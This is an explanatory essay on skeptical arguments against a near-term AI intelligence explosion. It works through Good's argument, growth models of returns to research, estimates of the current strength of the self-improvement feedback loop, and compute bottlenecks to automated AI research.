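# Skeptical arguments against a near-term intelligence explosion

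## What an intelligence explosion forecast claims and what skeptics dispute

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that improve AI make progress accelerate, so that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Nobody has seen one. Some forecasters expect the first to begin as early as 2027. Skeptics think it will come much later or not at all, though many of them also expect AI to go on improving very fast. The question used to belong mostly to philosophers and novelists. It has become a practical one because AI developers now get most of their code from their own models, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

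### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design one better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

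Everything up to "could design a better machine" follows from the definition, but the explosion does not. A machine that designs a better machine has produced one improvement, and an explosion needs further improvements that don't shrink too fast. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the fourth is 2.5% better than the third, with the gain continuing to halve each time. Every machine in the series designs a better successor, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

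Good's argument, then, leaves out a premise about returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a system gets back for the intelligence it puts into improving itself. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky also popularized the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Such a loop can exist without causing an intelligence explosion, so people who argue about whether "RSI is here" often mean different things.

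Some forecasters after Good thought the mechanism mattered little, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, declared in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, and that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the exponential improvement of microchips to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful, saying that a transformation was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence (AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) proved feasible. Most of the forecasts now in dispute are probabilistic, like Bostrom's, but they are based on the process that Vinge dismissed, which makes them easier to test.

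### The loop today

The modern version requires only AI that is good at AI research, whereas Good's required a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Better AI then adds research labor, which produces better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI.

AI research labor could grow very quickly because software is easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power, or compute, could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Developers use compute to train AI models, run them, and test research ideas. The compute used to test ideas is called experiment compute.

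AI could also help to design and build better chips, but chip factories take years to build, while a better algorithm can be used immediately. This is why much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data alone drive progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Researchers track hardware and software progress together using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a company doubles its chips and finds a training method that reaches the same result with a third of the computation, its effective compute grows sixfold. In a software explosion, effective compute grows rapidly without any additional chips.

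Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, breaks the loop into stages in a way that shows where each objection bites. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks three things:

1. When AI gets more capable, how much more research labor does that supply? An objector can answer that some tasks resist automation, and that people will have to go on doing them at human speed.
2. When labor grows, how much does total research effort grow? Researchers also need experiments, experiments need compute and data, and a long training run can take three months or more however clever the staff.
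3. When total effort grows, how much better does AI get? Perhaps less each time, because researchers pick the easy ideas first.

The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its three stages, so a skeptic only has to show that one stage is sufficiently weak. The third stage has received the most mathematical study, and in the simplest models an explosion requires the returns to research effort, r, to exceed 1.

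Both camps largely agree on how strong the feedback loop is now, but disagree about how its strength will change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026) multiplies rough estimates for the loop's stages and finds that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, also put today's productivity gains below the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close to it.

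An intelligence explosion does not require infinite growth. Years of progress in months would be enough, even if progress then leveled off, so the fact that nothing physical grows to infinity does not refute the forecast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the general point that growth can be faster than exponential without running to infinity. Suppose AI capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to two years, and the formula gives infinity at the end of the second year. If the doublings instead take a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, growth still speeds up forever, but the times add up without limit and the curve never reaches infinity on any date.

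### Three claims that travel together

People who expect an explosion usually expect several other things too. The philosopher Dan Williams separates them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three claims:

1. Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the resulting feedback will dramatically speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce superintelligence.
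3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, where electricity and the internet took decades.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) develops the third claim, that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

Each claim depends on the one before, and a skeptic can reject the forecast at any step. Salvaggio objects at an early one, arguing that AI has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which does not show that it is improving at the rest of research. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which models attempted the research questions of unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the attempts. The models managed the engineering but did badly at noticing that an approach had failed and starting again.

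Other skeptics might accept that AI research will soon run without people but still reject the second claim. Ramez Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction author, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI might become very good at raising the scores AI researchers care about without getting much better at the wider range of work that the economy pays for. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, grants that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything but argues that AI research is one of the exceptions that matter, because whatever AI discovers there makes the next models better across the board. Whether the second claim follows from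 the first therefore depends on how well narrow skill at research converts into general ability.

Some people who expect superintelligence soon also doubt that it will change the world at once. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that is superhuman across the board might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains, and regulators have rules. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, for example, but people would still have to manufacture, ship and administer it. This slower process is called diffusion, the spread of a technology from the laboratory into everyday use by firms, governments and people.

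A person who gives the first claim a 60% chance, and each of the next two a 60% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all three together about a 22% chance. That person can think each claim is probable if the earlier ones hold and still be skeptical of the forecast as a whole.

### Soon is different from runaway

Williams's first claim combines two predictions that Davidson separates. The first, short timelines, is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second, an intelligence explosion, is that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence. Evidence for the first is often not evidence for the second. For example, if AI passed a hard test of research skill next month, full automation would look closer, but the result wouldn't show whether ideas are getting harder to find.

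In response to the evaluation group METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, Davidson moved strongly toward short timelines but only moderately toward expecting an explosion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but says that how much acceleration would follow is less well understood. Conversely, someone could think full automation is fifteen years away and still expect an explosion as soon as it arrives.

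People debating an intelligence explosion tend to overlook the wide range of outcomes between little change and an explosion. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if feedback is too weak to accelerate it further. At triple speed, six years of progress at the old rate would take two. Davidson doubts that society could handle even this one-time speedup.

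*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It warned that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, if AI wrote twice as much code one month, some readers might take this as a sign that AI is beginning to drive its own improvement, while others might conclude only that the easy part of the research is getting easier.

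### The yardsticks

Much of the evidence comes as scores, and four terms recur.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks make models comparable, but they favor problems that fit on a test, as Salvaggio complains. A single benchmark also stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. METR relied on AECI and other unpublished data when it assessed the company, and the economics writer Noah Smith points out that outsiders have to guess how much of the result to believe. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) goes through the whole debate.

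An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take such a person eight hours, though the model itself might need ten minutes. The horizon doesn't measure performance on tasks unlike those in the test, which are mostly software tasks.

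Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's or a team's rate of work. Someone who finishes in one day what used to take two has an uplift of 2. People go wrong when they assume that uplift in one kind of work carries over to another. A programmer who codes twice as fast does not do research twice as fast, and a company whose researchers all work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

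### Who holds what

Most of the skeptics discussed here expect rapid AI progress but dispute that it will become a runaway process. Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Williams, who leans skeptical, reserves the word "responsible" for skeptics who acknowledge what AI can already do. He thinks their best arguments count against the speed and scale of the forecasts, but not the direction.

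On the skeptical side:

- Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, let alone run away.
- The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find, in Smith's summary, that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.
- The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for a singularity rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported.
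- The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", whose effects will spread over decades because people and institutions change slowly.

Among those who expect an explosion, or think one plausible:

- The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".
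- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave the interview that Williams cites for the claim that superintelligence would follow quickly.
- Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.
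- Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider an explosion possible on preliminary and partly mixed evidence, and want governments to prepare for one.

Davidson is one of those 22 authors but is harder to classify than the list suggests. About six weeks after the paper came out, having seen the METR assessment, Davidson said that whether progress would keep accelerating "still could go either way".

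## Growth models: do diminishing returns stop the feedback loop?

Economists modeled research that builds on its own results long before anyone applied such a model to AI. Charles Jones published a well-known version in 1995, partly to explain why rich countries kept hiring more researchers without growing any faster. Most of the mathematical dispute about an intelligence explosion is about the size of two exponents in that model.

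### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given stock of chips, and R for research effort. Then:

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and θ (theta) sets how productive research is to begin with.

λ (lambda) captures the waste in parallel work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. At λ = 0.5 they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

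β (beta) captures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.5, the team's percentage gain drops by about 30% each time the software doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ·R^λ·A^(−β). If β is positive and research effort stays fixed, growth slows as software improves. A company can keep the growth rate steady only by adding researchers. If λ and β are equal, for example, it has to double its research effort every time its software doubles.

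Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If a better algorithm halves the computation an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal, growth is exponential.

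The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. r equals λ/β, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

Setting R proportional to A works when better software makes AI cheaper to run. But some software advances make AI cheaper to train, which gives a developer smarter researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in ability is worth a proportional gain in numbers. They admit this assumption is questionable and note that it could underestimate the gain from smarter researchers, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

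Two illustrative cases, with invented exponents, show what the condition means in practice:

- With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 7%, so each doubling takes about 0.93 of the time of the last.
- With λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes four months, the third takes about three and a half months in the accelerating case and about five in the slowing case. That difference would be hard to detect in noisy data. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take two and a half years in the accelerating case and five and a half in the slowing case.

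Software can still improve a great deal if the feedback loop fizzles out, and acceleration can be gradual. In one accelerating case, the growth rate takes about four and a half years to reach ten times its starting value. By then software has improved ten-billion-fold, which may be more than is possible.

The condition does not depend on the constant θ. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same result with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Raising the baseline productivity of research speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. A company can therefore advance very fast while its loop is dying out, or have a self-amplifying loop before anyone sees progress accelerate.

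### Estimates of r

Skeptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. In its most famous example, doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

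This is good evidence that β is positive, but diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ. The chip example suggests that β is smaller. Density that doubles every two years grows at about 35% a year, while an 18-fold rise in research effort over four decades is growth of about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, which means that each doubling of effort produced several doublings of density, even though ideas for better chips became much harder to find.

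That r doesn't apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as labor. With the chips held fixed, only labor can grow, so the relevant r is lower. But the example does refute the simple argument that an explosion is impossible because ideas are getting harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about technology in general. Each improvement can take more work than the last while progress speeds up in calendar time, as long as more people can work in parallel and share results.

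Full automation would let research effort grow faster. Chan and colleagues write that even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made r central to the debate about AI software in a 2025 report for Forethought, where they argued that r could plausibly exceed 1. Wu and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that software progress does not accelerate without AI contributing to the research. The two claims are compatible, since the second only requires β to be positive.

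Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes values below 1, at which the feedback loop would die out. The central estimates favor an explosion, but not strongly enough to settle the question.

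Chan and colleagues estimate how fast an explosion would be by averaging the central estimates across the subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last, and the growth rate rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenfold rise takes about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

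The result depends heavily on the individual values of λ and β, which are hard to estimate separately from historical data. In a period of steady growth, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β, so the data mostly reveal the ratio. If the true exponents were half as large, with λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, r and steady growth would be the same, but the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months instead of 17. The smaller values also seem more natural. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes each of them more productive, rather than less productive because they get in each other's way.

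Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the estimate of r itself might be wrong. The one that most threatens the case for an explosion is that chips and software improved together. Some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help mainly when developers train with a lot of compute. If more chips made past software gains possible, r is lower when the stock of chips stops growing.

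Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover a model's initial training but leave out later training and the software that lets a model use tools. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who wrote papers in each subfield. If people in neighboring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate could be too high or too low.

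Even if r starts well above 1, it cannot stay there, because software will eventually approach computational and physical limits. The distance to those limits determines how big an explosion could get. Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate this size for Forethought in 2025. They varied the starting value of r from 0.4 to 3.6, as well as the initial speedup from automation and the distance to the limits.

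Two of the researchers who take an intelligence explosion most seriously estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. So even assuming full automation, they thought the most dramatic version was fairly unlikely.

### A million agents are not a million researchers

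The argument for an explosion relies on the huge number of AI researchers that a company could run. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that agent swarms, large groups of AI systems that work on a problem in parallel, will help as much as many people expect. This is an argument about λ in the growth equation.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord that roughly measures how the performance of swarms grows with their size. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four processed about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time at twice the cost.

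More generally, running ten times as many agents helps only about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which implies a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If that pattern held, a million agents would be worth 700 to 16,000 times as much work from a single agent. Naam is right that the headline number is misleading, by a factor of at least 60.

But a large discount on the size of the workforce doesn't imply that the loop is too weak. That depends on whether swarms waste more effort than the human researchers whose record went into the estimates of r. Clark writes that swarms seem to waste effort much as human teams do, which gives little reason to lower r. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an explosion less likely. With the β of 0.5 from the illustrative cases, the measured range of λ gives an r between about 0.95 and 1.4.

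The measurement makes a slower explosion more likely than a faster one. It fits the halved exponents, under which a tenfold speedup takes 32 months, much better than it fits a λ of 1.40. But it comes from swarms doing tasks, and a research program with a million agents might waste much more effort than they did, or less.

### How strong is the loop today?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. To find out whether the feedback can sustain itself before then, Wu and colleagues, a team led by Tom Cunningham of METR, trace an improvement around the loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

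1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is r again, except that research effort now includes experiment compute as well as labor. The team estimates that both have been tripling every year, so the return is 1.
2. The extra research effort that a company gets from a more capable model. Nobody has measured this well.
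3. The gain in capability from more efficient software. Using Epoch AI's index, the ECI, the team puts this at about 6.5, meaning that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points.

With the first number at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

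The team then roughly estimates the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

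Naam plots the strength of the loop with the same model but concludes that it is 5 to 10 times too weak, whereas a strength of 0.56 is too weak by a factor of less than two. A plausible reason for the gap is that speeding up researchers does not speed up research by the same amount. Wu and colleagues note that labor is only one input to research, and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor has a weight of one third on a logarithmic scale, a fourfold gain in labor raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.6.

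The table shows the results of the team's formula for several inputs the team reports. The twofold gain is the top of the range from a METR survey of technical workers, and the last row uses a much higher estimate of how fast software efficiency improves.

| Reported gain in productivity over 16 ECI points | How it counts | Software efficiency per year | Strength of the loop (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
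| 4 times | in full | 3 times | 0.56 |
| 2 times | in full | 3 times | 0.28 |
| 4 times | for a third | 3 times | 0.19 |
| 2 times | for a third | 3 times | 0.09 |
| 4 times | in full | 10 times | 1.18 |

In the two rows that give labor a weight of one third, the loop is about 5 and 11 times too weak to reach the threshold, which nearly matches Naam's range. The model therefore produces Naam's estimate with cautious but reasonable inputs. But the last row puts the loop above the threshold, and its tenfold rate of software progress is also a published estimate. These inputs are too uncertain to show with confidence how strong the loop is, and Naam agrees that the field needs better data. Smith, who published Naam's essay, remained agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions.

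The size of an ECI point doesn't affect this calculation, even though the unit is arbitrary. If Epoch AI stretched its scale so that one point became two, each point would add half as much research effort, but each software advance would add twice as many points, so the product would stay the same.

Averaging over 16 points is a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, and observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 points multiplied engineers' productivity by 1.25 and the last 8 multiplied it by a further 3.2. The total gain is still fourfold and the average strength is still 0.56, but the strength over the last 8 points is about 0.95. The loop could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is well below it.

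### The rising price of progress

In November 2026 Garicano and Imas published *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, which examines diminishing returns in terms of money. Smith reports that they compared AI progress with spending on research and estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement. They are skeptical because they found that progress is becoming more expensive.

The growth equation predicts this rising price for any positive β. If a company triples its research spending and gets 1.5 times as much progress per year, its progress has sped up, but each unit costs twice as much. As long as people and purchased chips do most of the research, the rising price limits how long the company can continue, because investors eventually run out of money or patience. This is a strong argument against extrapolating the recent acceleration.

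The rising price of progress is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because the price could rise steadily whether r is 0.7 or 1.4. The two values differ in whether better software expands the research workforce faster than the problems get harder, and we can learn little about that from a period in which companies mostly paid for their extra effort. Naam's related point, that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace, holds up better. If so, some of the help that AI gives researchers offsets the growing difficulty, and a lab could report large productivity gains without any acceleration in progress.

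More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Wu and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither kind of loop could sustain alone. They leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect these loops to be slower. Showing that the software loop is too weak would therefore rule out a software intelligence explosion, but not every kind of acceleration.

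The model also allows for spurts that look like the start of an explosion and then stop. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost $50 million each, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it free cuts the total to $50 million, so efficiency can at most double until somebody improves the other part.

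A low ceiling has the same effect. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double its speed. Wu and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which makes such spurts likely. During a spurt, the measured strength of the loop could temporarily exceed 1.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad argues against a more extreme hypothesis, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He gives five reasons to doubt it, and the growth models capture some of them much better than others.

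The parameter β represents Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find, and the models show that this reason isn't enough on its own to make the skeptical case. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, where one slow part of the process holds back everything else. These may be the most important thing the basic equation omits. Richer models include them as limits on compute, data or human labor that weaken the loop as the other inputs grow. Physical limits, another of Thorstad's five reasons, guarantee that r eventually falls below 1, but AI could go far beyond human ability before that happens.

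Thorstad's most interesting reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In areas such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. The ECI follows the same pattern, rising about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

But a linear rise in score can mean an exponential rise in research effort. If every point raised research effort by 15%, then 15 points would raise it about eightfold, and the loop would be near the threshold. So Thorstad is right about the shape of the relationship, but the conclusion about an explosion also depends on each step in ability helping research only a little.

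The remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This principle isn't part of any growth model because it concerns how much to trust the model itself. It has real force against forecasts of runaway growth, since no technology has ever improved itself at a runaway pace. The estimates of r are weak evidence against that record because they have wide error bars and come from a world where people did the research. The principle has less force against the milder forecast of a few years of progress in a single year, which departs less from what has already happened.

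### What a few years of data can settle

Fitting a growth model to past AI progress requires a formula for how software and compute combine. The usual choice is to multiply them, so that capability depends on A × T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which better software helps only up to a limit set by the available compute. Capability then depends on T multiplied by the smaller of A and T.

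As long as compute stays ahead of software, the two formulas give identical results, so data from such a period can't distinguish them, however long or precise the record. They differ when the stock of chips is fixed. Under the first formula, every software advance still raises capability, while under the second, capability stops rising once software catches up with compute. A software intelligence explosion would by definition happen with a fixed stock of chips, a condition developers have never faced.

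The truth probably lies between these extremes. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent algorithmic progress has been larger at large scales, which counts against the first formula and therefore against a simple extrapolation of r. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever-larger computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

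A second problem is how far the models must be extrapolated. As Chan and colleagues note, economists have tested them on technologies that grew by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve far higher rates. The equation implies that infinite labor would produce infinite progress in finite time, which is certainly false because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. We can't tell from the equation at what growth rate above a few percent it stops working.

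The models are more useful for rejecting bad arguments than for forecasting. They show that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, and that one can still happen despite diminishing returns. They also show which measurements would narrow the dispute. Wu and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor.

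The last of these matters a great deal, but outsiders have almost no data on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share in July would be 1% if it started at 0.01%, or 50% if it started at 0.5%.

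## Bottlenecks: can more AI labour replace experiments, chips and human judgement?

In the growth models in the previous section, research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers. But researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. Automated researchers leave fewer chips for experiments, because a company has to run both on the same stock. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to an intelligence explosion, though he thinks one is plausible.

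A skeptic can accept that clever AI would waste less compute by choosing experiments well and stopping hopeless ones early. But once every experiment is well designed, additional researchers have no spare compute to run more. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance needs more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

AI companies' spending shows how much they rely on experiments. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Both can copy ideas from richer rivals, but Epoch AI found that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so access to good ideas has evidently not removed the need to test them.

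### How a bottleneck caps research

Economists describe bottlenecks with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let L be research labor, human and AI together, and K be experiment compute, with both equal to 1 today. Research effort R is then:

R = [s·K^ρ + (1−s)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight s, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula is called a constant-elasticity function because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs.

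When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As labor L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and with K fixed at 1, research effort approaches a ceiling of s^(1/ρ). If s = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 times today's research effort at σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 16 times at σ = 0.8 (ρ = −0.25). There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher.

| σ | Research effort with 2 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
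|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when fully automated research would lead to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies: r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight, 1 − s, must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, a fixed team of humans could have caused an explosion without AI.

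Even the middle case requires a high r. If companies divide their budgets efficiently and salaries make up about a third of research costs, s is about two thirds and r has to exceed 3, whereas the central estimates in the previous section ran from 1.2 to 1.9.

Even with a ceiling on research effort, automation can speed up progress for a while. Suppose it pushed effort straight to a ceiling of 16, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, at a company whose software had been doubling every four months. Growing difficulty would bring progress back to its old speed after eight more doublings, which would take about 11 months instead of 32. With a ceiling of 2, the burst would end after two doublings, which would take about six months instead of eight. So anyone who thinks σ is below 1 also has to say how far below, because automation would be barely noticeable at 0.5 but would allow almost three years of progress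 in one at 0.8.

### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by shifting their spending toward compute, they were substituting compute for labor and σ is above 1, whereas a shift toward researchers would put σ below 1.

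The first version of the calculation counts raw compute. Compute per employee rose more than enough to offset its falling price, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a limited supply of chips would not prevent an explosion.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest models, dividing research compute by training compute. Each unit of compute got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments even as they became more expensive, which is a sign that researchers can't do without them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

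Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The second makes more sense if small experiments reveal little about large models, but it rests on weaker data. They had no yearly figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

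The ratio also looks doubtful. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in the same year implies about nine dollars of other research compute for every dollar spent on final training runs, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. An error in the ratio would affect the regression's results only if it changed from year to year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

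### The case for a high ceiling

Skeptics often borrow an estimate of σ from other fields because there is no good measurement for AI research. A common estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of 5 or 6 times. The estimates Davidson cites from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times.

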